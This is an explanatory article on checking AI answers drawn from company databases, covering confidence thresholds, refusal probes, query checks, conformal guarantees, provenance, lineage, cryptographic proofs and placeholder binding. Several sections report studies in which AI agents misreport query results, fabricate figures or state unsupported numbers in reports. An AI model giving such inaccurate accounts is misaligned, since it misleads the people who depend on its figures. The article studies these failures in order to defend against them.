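The sum runs over all the possible tokens. If the model gives the columns `amount` and `total` a probability of 50% each, the entropy is 0.69. If it gives one of them 99% and the other 1%, the entropy is 0.06. The researchers use the highest entropy in the query as the uncertainty of the whole query, because one wrong column is enough to make the result wrong. They then use a simple statistical model, fitted to queries whose correctness is known, to determine which levels of uncertainty are too high.

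They tested this on T5 and Llama 3 models, and used a similar measure for GPT-4. The best version caught 80% of errors on average, but 36% of the queries it rejected were correct. When the databases or the types of query differed from those in the training data, users got a correct answer to only one or two of every five requests. The method did much better on EHRSQL's hospital questions, where the test set was more like the training data, and for some models only about 10% of the rejected queries were correct.

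Confidence was also more useful for detecting unanswerable questions than for detecting wrong queries for answerable ones. It tended to be high when a model misinterpreted a relevant question and lower when the data held no answer. A confidence threshold is therefore less useful against silent errors like the faulty join that returned 175. This finding may not hold for current models, because most of the models in the study were trained specifically on answerable questions. Unanswerable questions were unfamiliar to them but might not be to a general-purpose model.

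The rule above works only if the confidence is also calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the queries the system rates as 80% likely to be correct are correct. The raw scores in the study were not calibrated. Statistical adjustment made them reliable on EHRSQL but not on unfamiliar databases or new types of query. A company that installs a system on its own tables faces a similar problem unless it adjusts the scores using its own questions.

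### Detecting a problem before the model writes SQL

*LatentRefusal* (Ren, Hu and colleagues, 2026) decides whether to decline a question before the language model writes any SQL. As the model processes the schema and the question, it turns them into long lists of numbers, called internal states. A probe, which is a much smaller network trained on questions labelled answerable or unanswerable, takes these numbers from a middle layer of the model and estimates the probability that the question is answerable. The system declines if this probability is below a threshold. Ambiguous questions count as unanswerable. The language model is unchanged, and the probe adds about two milliseconds.

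They tested the probe on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, and compared it with a larger model, DeepSeek-Chat, that decided from instructions alone. These are the F1 scores:

| Test questions | Probe on Llama | Probe on Qwen | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's finance and staff data | 99.6% | 98.8% | 97.2% |
| AMBROSIA (ambiguous questions) | 80.2% | 80.9% | 70.3% |
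| TriageSQL | 87.7% | 87.1% | 77.8% |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension, no database) | 86.6% | 88.6% | 87.4% |

The probe's advantage is largest on AMBROSIA and TriageSQL. On the company's data, even plain instructions worked almost as well. Part of the probe's advantage comes from its training on other questions from each dataset, which DeepSeek-Chat did not have. Ren and colleagues say that about 300 labelled questions are enough to train the probe, but that it needs new training for each setting. It works only with models whose internal states the company can read, which excludes most commercial models that run on a vendor's servers.

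The probe sometimes fails when the database has a column similar to the right one. Ren and colleagues give the example of `revenue` and `gross_profit`. This is a serious weakness, since a model tends to substitute a similar column when the right one is missing.

### Checking the query before showing the answer

Alrashed and colleagues, who work at Google, check the finished query instead. Their system shows the answer only if a separate copy of the model accepts the query, and declines otherwise. They compare three checks:

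1. **Direct critique.** The model sees the question and the SQL and judges whether they match.
2. **Round trip.** The model translates the SQL back into a question without seeing the original. It then compares the two questions and rates their similarity from 1 to 5.
3. **Synthetic execution.** The model invents a small database and works out what the answer to the question should be on that data. The system runs the query there and compares the results.

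The round trip uses the same idea as TQA, except that a model makes the comparison instead of the user. Synthetic execution would be more useful for the shop's faulty join, because a made-up order with two refunds would expose the double counting.

The researchers tested the checks on queries for Spider, BIRD and a smaller benchmark called KaggleDBQA. These are the outcomes per 100 questions, calculated from their coverage and accuracy figures:

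| Check | Right answers | Wrong answers | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 27 | 0 |
| Direct critique | 68 | 21 | 11 |
| Round trip | 63 | 19 | 18 |
| Synthetic execution | 57 | 15 | 28 |
| All three must accept | 49 | 10 | 41 |

If the system returns only answers that pass all three checks, 83% of them are right, up from 73%. The checks remove 17 wrong answers but also 24 right ones, so they are worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good. The round trip and synthetic execution together take more than 90 seconds.

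The checks are probably better than these figures suggest, because many of the reference queries were faulty. Alrashed and colleagues examined 90 of the reference queries that synthetic execution had rejected and found that 63 were wrong or belonged to ambiguous questions. After correcting for this, they estimate that synthetic execution rejects about 4% of correct queries instead of 17%, and accepts about 41% of wrong ones instead of 60%. The benchmarks contain few deliberately unanswerable questions, so the test provides little evidence of how the checks would handle them.

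### What a conformal guarantee promises

The methods so far come with no promise about how many wrong answers will get through. Conformal risk control provides one. It sets the threshold with a group of calibration questions whose correct answers are known. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, test a simple version that works as follows:

1. The model writes 50 queries for a question, with some randomness so that they can differ.
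2. The system runs the queries and groups those that return the same result.
3. It picks a query from the largest group. Its confidence is that group's share of the usable queries.
4. For each possible threshold, it counts the calibration questions that it would answer wrongly. If there are *n* calibration questions and *w* wrong answers, it chooses the lowest threshold at which (*w* + 1)/(*n* + 1) is no more than the target risk α.
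5. It declines any new question for which its confidence is below the threshold.

With 254 calibration questions and a target of 10%, the threshold can let through at most 24 wrong answers, because 25/255 is just under 10%.

The probability that the system answers a new question and gets it wrong is guaranteed to be at most α. This guarantee requires the new question and the calibration questions to be exchangeable, which roughly means they come from the same source and their order does not matter.

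A refusal does not count as an error, so a system that answers 40 questions out of 100 and gets 10 of them wrong meets a 10% target, although a quarter of its answers are wrong. The probability is also an average over all questions and over the choice of calibration questions. The system could be wrong far more often on questions about refunds, for example, if it were wrong less often on others. The guarantee no longer applies if employees begin to ask new kinds of question, or if the calibration questions are all answerable but some of the employees' questions are not.

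The confidence measure can be misleading because repeated queries often share one interpretation of an ambiguous question, as Xu, Lin and Ma found. The system would also report full confidence if the model substituted the same related column in all 50 queries.

### A certified risk of 10% that was nearer 20%

The guarantee also depends on what counts as wrong during calibration. Systems that measure confidence by agreement between query results usually count a query as correct if its result matches that of a reference query on a single database. The BIRD audits showed that a wrong query can match by chance and that the reference query can itself be wrong. The guarantee still holds mathematically, but it limits how often the system's results differ from the reference results, not how often they mislead the user.

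Liu and colleagues measured the difference with four models that specialise in SQL and the 508 questions of Spider-Realistic, a variant of Spider. They calibrated the system in the usual way for a target of 10%, then checked its answers against a stricter standard, which requires the two queries to agree on several databases with the same schema. The risk was 2.7 to 10.2 percentage points higher by this standard than by the system's own labels.

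The stricter standard made mistakes too, so the researchers asked two SQL experts to judge the answers of two of the models without knowing how either standard had labelled them:

| | XiYan-32B | Kwai-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Target risk | 10% | 10% |
| Risk according to the experts | 20.0% | 17.2% |
| Answers the stricter standard accepted that the experts judged wrong | 17.7% | 15.1% |
| Answers the stricter standard rejected that the experts judged wrong | 36.8% | 36.3% |

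A buyer who relied on the 10% figure would therefore have received nearly twice as many wrong answers as expected. The stricter standard would not have fixed this, because the experts accepted most of the answers that failed it and rejected some that passed. Many of these acceptable answers failed because the question was unclear or the reference query was faulty. Liu and colleagues estimate from a further expert review that 17.5% of the 508 questions have a faulty reference query.

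The expert figures cover only two models and one run of each, and the researchers used the stricter standard's label where the experts gave no judgement. The exact size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but the experts found risk above the target with every method the researchers tried for handling the doubtful cases.

A company can avoid the benchmark's faults by calibrating with its own employees' questions and having analysts decide which answers are right. This takes work, especially for a strict target, because the formula requires 1/(*n* + 1) to be no more than α. A target of 1% therefore needs at least 99 labelled questions, even if the system gets none wrong. With exactly 99, a single wrong answer raises the threshold until the system declines that question. The analysts would also have to include unanswerable questions in the same proportion as employees ask them, and mark any figure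 the system gives in reply to them as wrong.

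## Provenance and lineage

Even a well-calibrated system gives some wrong answers, and a user who doubts a figure needs a record of how it was produced. A system can keep four such records. Two of them, the query text and the source rows behind the result, make up query provenance. The third, data lineage, covers the history of the tables before the query ran. The fourth, the execution log, lists the queries the database ran, with their times and results.

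These records reveal different errors. The shop's net revenue in March was 275, and the table shows what a careful reader could find in each record behind the wrong figures:

| Figure | Query text | Source rows | Data lineage | Execution log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175 (faulty join) | A join that can repeat or drop orders | Order 1 twice, order 2 missing | Nothing unusual | Nothing unusual |
| 360 (gross, not net) | No mention of refunds | No refunds | Nothing unusual | Nothing unusual |
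| 475 (order 2 loaded twice) | Nothing unusual | Order 2 twice | Two loads of the same file | Nothing unusual |
| 257 (misreported) | Nothing unusual | Nothing unusual | Nothing unusual | The query returned 275 |
| 310 (fabricated) | No query | No rows | No tables | No successful query |

A product that shows only the SQL gives users one column of this table.

### Where, why and how

Database researchers describe a query result's source rows in several ways. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes why-provenance, the source data that influenced whether a result exists, from where-provenance, the places from which the query copied a value. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) adds how-provenance, which also records how the query combined the rows.

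Suppose the manager asks which months had orders that customers later returned in part or in full:

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT orders.month
FROM orders JOIN refunds ON refunds.order_no = orders.order_no;
```

The result is one row, "March". Call the rows of `orders` o1 to o4 and the three refunds (10, 15 and 60) r1 to r3. The result then has these descriptions, using the definitions in a survey by Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), *Provenance in Databases*:

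| Description | For the result "March" |
|---|---|
| Where-provenance | The month cells of o1 and o3 |
| Set of contributing rows | o1, o3, r1, r2, r3 |
| Why-provenance | {o1, r1}, {o1, r2}, {o3, r3} |
| How-provenance | o1·r1 + o1·r2 + o3·r3 |

Each set in the why-provenance is a witness, meaning that its rows are enough to produce the result without any others. The plain set of contributing rows does not show this. (Cheney and colleagues call that set the "lineage" of the result, which is a narrower use of the word than in data lineage.)

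Where-provenance helps little with most business figures, because a query computes a total instead of copying it from a source cell. It is more useful for names and labels that appear in several tables. In an example from Cheney and colleagues, a travel agency's name is in both the table of agencies and the table of tours. Two queries that always return the same names can copy them from different tables, and where-provenance shows which table each query used.

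Why-provenance has a different limitation, because a set cannot show that a row contributed more than once. The shop's faulty join counts order 1 twice, so detecting the error requires provenance that tracks repetition.

### Multiplying and adding tags

Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen compute how-provenance by giving every source row a tag and carrying the tags through the query by three rules:

- When a join combines two rows, multiply their tags.
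- When several rows lead to the same result row, add their tags.
- When a row fails a condition, multiply its tag by 0. When it passes, multiply by 1.

In the example, the join produces three rows with the tags o1·r1, o1·r2 and o3·r3. All three have the month March, so `DISTINCT` merges them and adds their tags, which gives the expression in the table. A product means the query used the rows together, and a sum means its terms are alternative ways to get the result.

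Unlike a list of rows, the expression shows whether a result would still hold if some of its source rows were wrong. If the refund of 60 turns out to be a clerical error, setting r3 to 0 leaves o1·r1 + o1·r2, so March still had a refund. If order 1 was also an error, the whole expression becomes 0 and March drops out of the result.

Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen describe a subtler case in which a query joins a table with itself and can use a row twice. Two of its results come from the same two source rows, *r* and *s*, but the first has the provenance 2*r*² + *rs* and the second has 2*s*² + *rs*. If *r* is wrong, removing it eliminates the first result but not the second. Someone who knew only that both results depended on *r* and *s* could not tell which one would survive.

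The tags follow most of the rules of school arithmetic. Order and grouping do not matter, multiplication distributes over addition, and 0 and 1 behave as usual, but there is no subtraction. Mathematicians call any system with these rules a commutative semiring. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen proved that the standard laws for rearranging joins, unions and conditions hold for tagged tables exactly when the tags form such a system. Databases use these laws to rearrange queries so that they run faster.

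The same expression can also serve several purposes, depending on what replaces the tags. Replacing every tag with 1 in the refund example gives 3, the number of times March would appear without `DISTINCT`. When security levels replace the tags, a product takes the stricter level and a sum takes the looser one. If everyone in the shop may see orders but refunds are confidential, the result "March" is confidential too.

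Two queries that always return the same result can still have different how-provenance, for example if one contains an unnecessary join. Two correct translations of a question may therefore come with different provenance records.

### Provenance of a total

Tags on rows show whether a result exists, but deleting a row also changes the value of a total. *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen, 2011) illustrates the difficulty with a department that has three salaries, 20, 10 and 15. Listing the total for every combination of rows that might remain after deletions would take seven entries for these three rows, and the number roughly doubles with each extra row.

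Their solution is to attach the tag to each value inside the sum:

```
p1⊗20 + p2⊗10 + p3⊗15
```

The symbol ⊗ pairs a tag with a value without multiplying them. Once numbers replace the tags, it becomes ordinary multiplication. If the first row occurs twice, the second three times and the third once, the total is 2×20 + 3×10 + 1×15 = 85. A simple sum needs only one term per row, and the method also works for minimums and maximums.

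The shop's faulty query subtracts the sum of the refunds from the sum of the order amounts, over the three rows of its join. That is the same as subtracting row by row and adding up the differences:

```
(o1·r1)⊗90 + (o1·r2)⊗85 + (o3·r3)⊗0
```

With a 1 for every tag, this gives 175. Order 1 contributes twice, once with 90 and once with 85. Order 3 contributes 0, which is right because the shop refunded it in full. Order 2 is missing. The correct query has this provenance, with refunds as negative values:

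```
  o1⊗100 + o2⊗200 + o3⊗60
+ (o1·r1)⊗(−10) + (o1·r2)⊗(−15) + (o3·r3)⊗(−60)
```

This gives 275. Order 1 appears three times, once for its own amount and twice because the query uses its month to date the two refunds, so a reader cannot treat every repetition as a mistake. The first query is wrong because it includes the amount of 100 in two terms, an error partly hidden by the differences 90 and 85. Showing order amounts and refunds in separate columns would make the error easier to see.

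A list of source rows would be enough to show that order 2 is missing from the figure of 175. It would not expose the error in the variant that keeps orders without refunds and returns 375, because that query uses the same rows as the correct one, every March order and every refund, and differs only in how often it counts order 1.

Software for recording all this lags behind the theory. *ProvSQL* (2025) presents a provenance system and compares it with others on TPC-H, a standard set of 22 business-style queries. ProvSQL ran six of the queries unmodified, and none of the systems could run the other 16 without changes. Conditions on totals, as in "which months had revenue above 300?", were particularly hard to handle because whether a month belongs in the result depends on a sum that is itself an expression containing many tags. *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus* (2026)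 describes the first complete implementation for such queries, 15 years after Amsterdamer and colleagues proposed a way to represent them. Company questions use such conditions very often, so a vendor that promises the source rows behind every figure probably cannot deliver them in this exact form.

### Totals over millions of rows

The provenance of a total over five million orders has at least five million terms. At 20 bytes each, they take up at least 100 megabytes, which is too much for anyone to read. The system does not have to store all of this with every answer. Notes on *Provenance in Databases* contrast an eager approach, which computes the provenance along with the result, with a lazy one, which infers it later from the query, its input and its output. The lazy approach saves space but works only if the input is still available unchanged.

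A reader needs a summary in either case. For the faulty join, a good one would be: "This total adds up three order amounts from two orders. It leaves out one March order." The same wording works for a large company, with figures such as 5.1 million amounts from 4.3 million orders and 600,000 orders left out. A manager could notice that something was wrong without reading any SQL, though repeated amounts can also be legitimate.

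Ordinary provenance cannot supply the second half of that summary because it covers only the rows that contributed to the result. To report the missing order, the system has to run another query for all March orders and compare the results. *Nlprovenans* (Deutch, Frost and colleagues, 2018) develops explanations for answers missing from a result.

The choice of summary also determines which errors a reader can find. If a clerk typed 60,000 instead of 60 for order 3, the counts would look normal, but a list of the ten largest contributions would expose the mistake. That list would not reveal a join that repeats thousands of small orders. In *Human-Data Interaction, Exploration, and Visualization Systems in the AI Era*, Fekete, Hu and colleagues (2026) use the term "verification cost" for the time and effort it takes to assess an output. They also warn that interfaces that hide joins by presenting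 the joined data as a single table introduce subtle errors of meaning. A summary reduces this time and effort, but it can hide the join in the same way.

### Explanations that reuse the words of the question

Instead of tags, a system can present provenance as a sentence. Deutch, Frost and Gilad (2017), in *Provenance for Natural Language Queries*, built such a system, NLProv, on top of NaLIR. It works in four steps:

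1. NaLIR translates the question into a query, and NLProv stores which word of the question led to which part of the query.
2. A provenance-aware engine runs the query and records which values in the database satisfied each part.
3. NLProv puts these values in place of the corresponding words in the question.
4. If a result has several explanations, NLProv groups them by what they share, or replaces details with counts and ranges.

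One example question for NLProv asks for the organisations of authors who published in database conferences after 2005. The answer alone would be "TAU", for Tel Aviv University. NLProv adds the name of an author there, the title of a paper, the conference and the year. In the small example, TAU has five such explanations. A grouped version mentions each author once and lists that author's papers by conference. The shortest summary gives only the totals, two authors and four papers in two conferences, and the date range, 2006 to 2014.

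Fifteen non-experts rated explanations for a total of 98 questions on a scale from 1 to 5. Where a result had several explanations, they rated the summaries 4.82 on average for being understandable, compared with 4.58 for the grouped version. They also rated the summaries slightly higher for detail (4.82 against 4.74), although a summary contains less. Deutch and colleagues suspect that clearer sentences seemed more complete. The ratings show that people liked the explanations, but the researchers did not plant any wrong answers to test whether people would notice them.

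Some errors can also be expected to slip through. If a word at the end of a branch in the question's grammar has no counterpart in the query, it stays in the explanation unchanged. This is harmless for words like "who", but if the query dropped one of the user's conditions, the explanation could still include that condition's wording and make it look as if the query had applied it. TQA's restatements avoided this risk because they started from the SQL.

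NLProv does not handle totals, counts or averages, so it could not explain the shop's net revenue. Deutch and colleagues mention summarising what individual rows contribute to an aggregate as a challenge for later work.

### The history of a table

All these methods start from the rows that were in the database when the query ran. Data lineage describes how the rows got there. Suppose a program builds the shop's `orders` table every night from two other systems, the till and the website, and removes sales tax. Table-level lineage would list the till and the website as sources of `orders`. Column-level lineage would trace `orders.amount` to the amount paid at the till, the total on the website and the tax rate.

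Two standards let different programs exchange such records. The World Wide Web Consortium published one of them, PROV, in 2013 as a general vocabulary for describing the history of anything from a table to a news photograph. It describes entities (such as a file or a table), activities (such as last night's data load) and agents (the people or programs responsible). Standard relations link the load to the files it used, the table to the load that generated it, and the load to the agent responsible for it.

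OpenLineage is an open standard for data pipelines. A scheduling tool or database sends an event when a job starts, finishes or fails. The event identifies the job, the run, and the datasets that the run read and wrote. It can also list the input columns behind each output column, distinguishing columns that supply a value from those that only affect which rows count, through a join, a filter or a grouping. *Why and Where* draws a similar distinction between the places that data came from and the other data that influenced it.

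Records of individual runs can expose two common faults. If last night's load failed, the latest successful run is two days old, and a figure for "this month" is missing yesterday's sales. If the load ran twice on the same file, there are two successful runs instead of one, which would explain the 475. Neither fault would change a diagram of which column feeds which.

Column-level lineage can also reveal a wrong source, for instance if `orders` is a copy that an analyst made for a test in January. It cannot reveal a fault inside a source that everyone considers the right one. With OpenAI's logging fault, for example, an investigator could have used lineage to find the log but not the reason for the undercount.

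Lineage also does not help much with a badly written query. The faulty query that returned 175 and the correct one that returned 275 have identical column-level lineage, because both take amounts from the same two columns, join on the same order number and filter on the same month.

Lineage helps even less when the query answers a different question from the one the user asked. If the manager wanted net revenue and got 360, the figure is wrong for that purpose even though every source is current and official. At best, lineage gives a hint. For the query that used `warehouse = 'North'` for the northern region, it would show that the column comes from the dispatch system, and a manager might then realise that the column does not record where customers live.

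### What bank supervisors require

Large banks have had to keep records of this kind for years. In 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, published fourteen principles for risk data, known as BCBS 239. BankingHub's *New ECB guidelines on risk data aggregation and risk reporting* lists them in four groups: governance and infrastructure, the ability to aggregate risk data, risk reporting, and supervisory review. Banks must be able to produce accurate, complete and timely totals of their risks, and must reconcile and validate the reports that contain those totals.

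The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, explained what it expects in a guide published in May 2024. As Flabat (2024) summarises it in *Integrated data architecture*, banks need complete and up-to-date lineage for each data attribute (roughly, each column), from capture through extraction and transformation to loading. The requirement covers only the critical data behind the main risk indicators. According to passages that the software vendor Solidatus reproduces in *What is Data Lineage?*, the ECB told banks in its *Feedback statement on responses to the public consultation* (2024) that lineage between whole systems would not be enough.

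Few banks meet the standard. The Basel Committee (2023) examined 31 of the world's largest banks and found that all of them had more work to do to reach or keep full compliance. Only two complied fully, as GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, points out, and no principle was fully in place at every bank. On a scale from 1 to 4, the average rating rose by 0.03 between 2019 and 2022. The consultancy Forvis Mazars (2024) notes that average ratings fell for timeliness and for the accuracy and clarity of risk reports. In its guide, the ECB (2024) calls adequate capabilities "still the exception". The Basel Committee's January 2026 newsletter, *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*, discusses continuing difficulties but is more qualitative, so the official ratings from 2022 seem to be the most recent.

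The principles also cover matters such as governance, so a low rating does not mean that a bank's figures are often wrong. But most of these banks had still not complied fully after a decade, despite their wealth and pressure from their supervisors. A typical company that connects an AI agent to its database is unlikely to have better lineage.

Lineage is also more useful for checking a bank's risk report than it would be for checking the answer to an employee's question. The bank has defined each indicator in advance, so if the sources and calculations are right, the figure usually is too. An employee who types "What was revenue in March?" has not chosen a definition of revenue, and even a perfect history of the tables would not provide one.

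### What connects the displayed query to the figure

The argument for showing the query also assumes that the query on the screen is the one that produced the figure. Some designs do not ensure this. If the language model writes the whole reply, including the SQL, it may retype the query with a small change, or show its final version when the figure came from an earlier attempt. It is safer to have ordinary software copy the query from the execution log.

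Databases such as Snowflake and BigQuery assign an identifier to every query they run. If the AI's answer includes the identifier, an analyst with the right permissions can look up the query's exact text, when it ran and whether it succeeded. This proves that the displayed query ran, but someone still has to check that the figure in the sentence matches its result. When an agent has run a dozen queries, each figure needs its own identifier, which some designs provide by citing results inside the sentence.

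An analyst can also rerun the stored query instead of asking the question again. At Thumbtack, asking again often led the agent to use other tables or another interpretation. But the data may have changed since the query first ran. If the customer returns order 2 in April for a full refund of 200, the correct query for March now gives 75, and the analyst cannot tell whether the earlier figure of 275 was a mistake.

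The remedy is to rerun the query on a snapshot of the data as they stood when it first ran. Many modern databases can reconstruct earlier versions of a table, but usually only for days or months, not years, so a company that wants to check older figures has to save its own copies. The query must also be repeatable. A query for "the last 30 days" covers a different period each time, unless the system records the dates it used. If these conditions hold and the second run returns 275, the query does produce that figure from those data.

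For staff who trust their own company's database, this is enough to satisfy the second premise, and it requires no new technology.

### Cryptographic proofs of a query result

Outsiders such as auditors or customers may not trust whoever runs the database, and they may have no right to see the data. Cryptographers have developed verifiable databases for them. As Botta, Bottoni and colleagues (2025) describe the idea, someone who holds only a short digest of a database can check any query result with a compact proof. The process has four steps:

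1. The owner of the database computes the digest, also called a commitment, and gives it to the people who will check results. Any change to the data would require a new digest.
2. A verifier chooses a query.
3. The owner runs the query and computes a proof that the result is correct for the committed data.
4. The verifier checks the proof against the digest, the query and the result, without running the query.

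*PoneglyphDB* (2024) explains how to construct such a proof from equations, in a way that keeps the data secret. Many operations require sorting a column, so the prover must show that the sorted column *R* contains the same values as the original column *D*. It does this with a random number α:

(*R*₁ + α)(*R*₂ + α)…(*Rₙ* + α) = (*D*₁ + α)(*D*₂ + α)…(*Dₙ* + α)

The order of the factors doesn't affect a product, so the products are equal if the columns hold the same values and almost certainly unequal if even one value differs. To prove a sum for each group, the prover sorts the rows by group and adds a column with a running total. An equation for each row checks that its running total is the previous one plus the new value, or just the new value where a group begins. The last running total in each group is that group's sum.

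To prove that a join is correct, the prover must show that the difference between the keys in each pair of joined rows is zero, and that the rows it left out have no match. Without the second check, it could omit rows that belong in the result.

For the shop's faulty join, these checks would confirm that order 2 does not belong in the result because it has no refund, and that order 1 belongs in it twice because it has two refunds. The proof would be valid, and the verifier would correctly accept 175 as the result of the query.

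Proofs used to be far too slow for everyday use, and they are still slow for large tables. These figures are for queries from TPC-H:

| System | Rows | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntegriDB | 6 million | 6,422 s | 0.23 s | 184 kB |
| PoneglyphDB | 60,000 | 161–313 s | 0.6–0.7 s | 9–30 kB |
| TruthTable | 1 million | 55 s | 0.03 s | 24 kB |

The first row is for a single query from *IntegriDB*, a 2015 system. PoneglyphDB's times are for three queries, one of which rose from 180 to 683 seconds when the main table grew to 240,000 rows. The last row gives averages from *TruthTable*, by Namboothiry, Shirzad and colleagues (2026). Their system can prove 17 of the 22 TPC-H queries, the widest coverage they know of. The systems ran different queries on different machines, so the comparison is rough. If TruthTable's time grew in proportion to the data, a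 table of a hundred million rows would take about an hour and a half.

Many queries need only a small part of a table, such as one customer's orders. *Rogue* (Pappas, Cai and Papadopoulos, 2026) presents a system that uses an index to find the relevant rows and proves only what it reads. On various TPC-H queries, it was between 150 and 11,000 times faster than PoneglyphDB. The work needed for an update depends only on how much has changed. Earlier systems of this kind had to repeat a slow preparation of the whole dataset, which would be impractical for a shop that records orders all day. The index helps less with a company's total revenue, which depends on every order.

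Some vendors already sell software that generates such proofs. Space and Time's software, described in *Verifiable Data for AI & Finance*, runs on a company's own computers and produces a proof with each SQL result, so that AI applications and auditors can verify calculations without access to the database. Proofs can also cover some searches that do not use SQL. *V3DB* (2026) provides them for vector search, which AI systems often use to find relevant documents, and likewise ties each proof to a committed snapshot.

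A proof lets someone who cannot see the data and does not trust the owner confirm what a second run of the query on a snapshot would confirm. It does not show that the committed data are true. If the pipeline loaded order 2 twice before the owner computed the digest, the wrong figure, 475, still gets a valid proof.

Neither a proof nor the simpler methods can show that the query answers the user's question. Suppose the manager asks for net revenue in the northern region and the system runs the query for the whole shop. The identifier leads to the right entry in the log, a second run on the snapshot returns 275 again, and a cryptographic proof of the result passes, but the manager still doesn't know the northern region's revenue. Namboothiry and colleagues describe their proof as covering "the verifier's SQL query", which assumes that the person checking the result chose the query and knows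 what it means. With an AI agent, the language model chooses the query, and the manager may be unable to read it.

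## Figures that no query produced, and designs that rule them out

Execution logs, lineage records and cryptographic proofs all describe a query or the data behind it. A fabricated figure has no query, so a reader can detect it from these records only by noticing that the query is missing. The argument for showing the query depends on the assumption that every figure in the answer came from one, and some designs try to guarantee this.

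### What counts as fabricated

A fabricated figure is one that no query or calculation produced, whether or not it happens to be true. These replies about the shop's March figures are all wrong, but only the last one is fabricated:

| Reply | What happened | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| "Net revenue was 175." | A query with a faulty join returned 175 | Silent error |
| "Net revenue was 257." | The query returned 275 | Misreported result |
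| "Refunds were 31% of gross revenue." | Queries returned 85 and 360, and the model divided wrongly | Wrong mental calculation |
| "Net revenue was 310." | The query timed out | Fabricated figure |

A mental calculation here means arithmetic that the model does while writing, instead of passing it to the database or another program. A reader who has both query results can work out that the right percentage is 23.6. No calculation produced the figure 310, so a reader can't check it by redoing the arithmetic.

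An outsider cannot always tell these apart. If the log contains a result of 275 and the reply gives 310, the model may have miscopied the result or generated 310 without using it. Most studies therefore count every unsupported number, whatever the reason.

### How often AI-written reports contain unsupported numbers

There is little direct evidence on fabricated figures in answers from company databases. Kolli and colleagues counted contradictions at Thumbtack, but these were mostly misreported results, since an answer can contradict a query result only if a query produced one. Studies of longer documents give a rough idea of the wider problem.

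In *MM-ReportBench*, Lin and Tang (2026) had 20 models write reports from real business tables. To check a number, three other models each wrote and ran SQL on the source table, and the number passed if at least two of their results were within 1% of it. By this test, 38.5% of the reports contained numerical errors. That rate includes miscopied values and bad arithmetic as well as invented figures, and the checking models can also write faulty queries.

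Long reports give a model many chances to slip. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, had four AI agents write 1,440 memos from company filings and split them into 77,272 claims. The filings contradicted only 1.2% to 1.8% of each agent's claims, but 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim. If each of *n* claims has the same independent probability *p* of being wrong, the probability of at least one error is

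1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

which is 45% for 50 claims with an error rate of 1.2%. The real shares were somewhat lower because errors tended to cluster in the same memos. Most of the contradicted claims gave a wrong value, and between 6% and 25%, depending on the agent, were wrong growth calculations. Human reviewers confirmed 188 of 200 contradictions. The true error rate could still be higher, because the paper has blanks where the results of its audit of "verified" claims should be.

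The measure closest to the definition of a fabricated figure comes from *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026). The study gave 230 finance questions to 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the program that runs the model and gives it tools. An auditing model compared each claim with the record of the agent's tool use, then checked unsupported claims against outside sources. Between 0.03% and 2.4% of claims were unsupported and false, and 0.9% to 47% of responses contained at least one such claim.

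GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.9% of responses. But 14.8% of its claims were true without any support in the record, presumably because the model remembered them from its training. The audit covered every kind of claim, not only numbers, but a number recalled this way is fabricated under the definition above, and no query would have produced it. Relying on recall would be riskier for a small shop's revenue last March, which a model has no memory of, than for the revenue of a listed company, which it can often recall.

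Claude Opus 5.5 answered without any recorded tool call in 57% of responses with one harness and 6% with another. A company can therefore reduce the problem by changing the harness, the software around the model, without changing the model.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

Invented figures may be rarer than real figures used in the wrong place. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) compared numbers in research papers written by AI agents with the agents' result files. Of 211 numbers that reported a result, 53 lacked proper support. Only 6 of these were missing from the files, and the agents may have calculated some of them without saving the result. The other 47 were real values from the wrong experiment, run or statistic. One paper reported a ratio of 1.57 that appeared in the files only as a running time of 1.57 seconds. Research papers differ from business reports,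 but an agent that runs a dozen queries could easily make the same kind of mistake, such as giving March's figure for April.

The simplest automatic check misses most of these mistakes because it looks for the number anywhere in the agent's output. In the study, this check accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues altered the last digits of a number to make it wrong, it still matched something 88% of the time because result files contain so many values. *Nomad* (2026) describes a stricter version that first looks for each number in the sources cited near it.

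Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a check that also compares the words around a number with the labels in the result files. It accepts the number only if it fits those labels better than ten slightly altered versions of it do. Of the 85 numbers that passed, 78 were properly supported. But about half of the well-supported numbers failed, so a failed check is a reason to look further, not evidence that the number was invented. On the same task, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 95% of the supported numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones. The automatic check accepted 7.

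### Binding each number to a result

Checks like these have to work out after the fact where a number came from. A system can avoid that by recording the link while the model writes. The simplest way is to have the model write a placeholder where the number belongs:

```
Net revenue in March was {net_revenue_march}.
```

Ordinary software then replaces the placeholder with the query's result, 275. The model never types that result, so it cannot turn 275 into 257. If the model invents a placeholder name, the software returns an error. The software must also reject any digits the model types outside a placeholder, or a fabricated figure can still appear in the answer.

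Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposes a method in which the model does type the number, but inside a tag that software checks before display. Solatorio works at the World Bank, and the method, PCN, has four steps:

1. The data source returns each value with an identifier and a description of what it measures, for which place and time, and in which unit.
2. The model writes the number inside a tag containing that identifier.
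3. The program that displays the answer looks up the identifier and compares the two numbers.
4. It marks the number as verified if they match and adds a warning if they do not. A number without a tag appears unmarked.

A policy sets how closely the numbers must match. It can require an exact match, or it can allow rounding, abbreviations such as "K" for thousand, or a small difference if the sentence includes a word like "about". In Solatorio's demonstration, the database gave economic growth in the Philippines in 2024 as 5.69201612823412%. The model wrote 5.69%, so the exact-match policy produced a warning.

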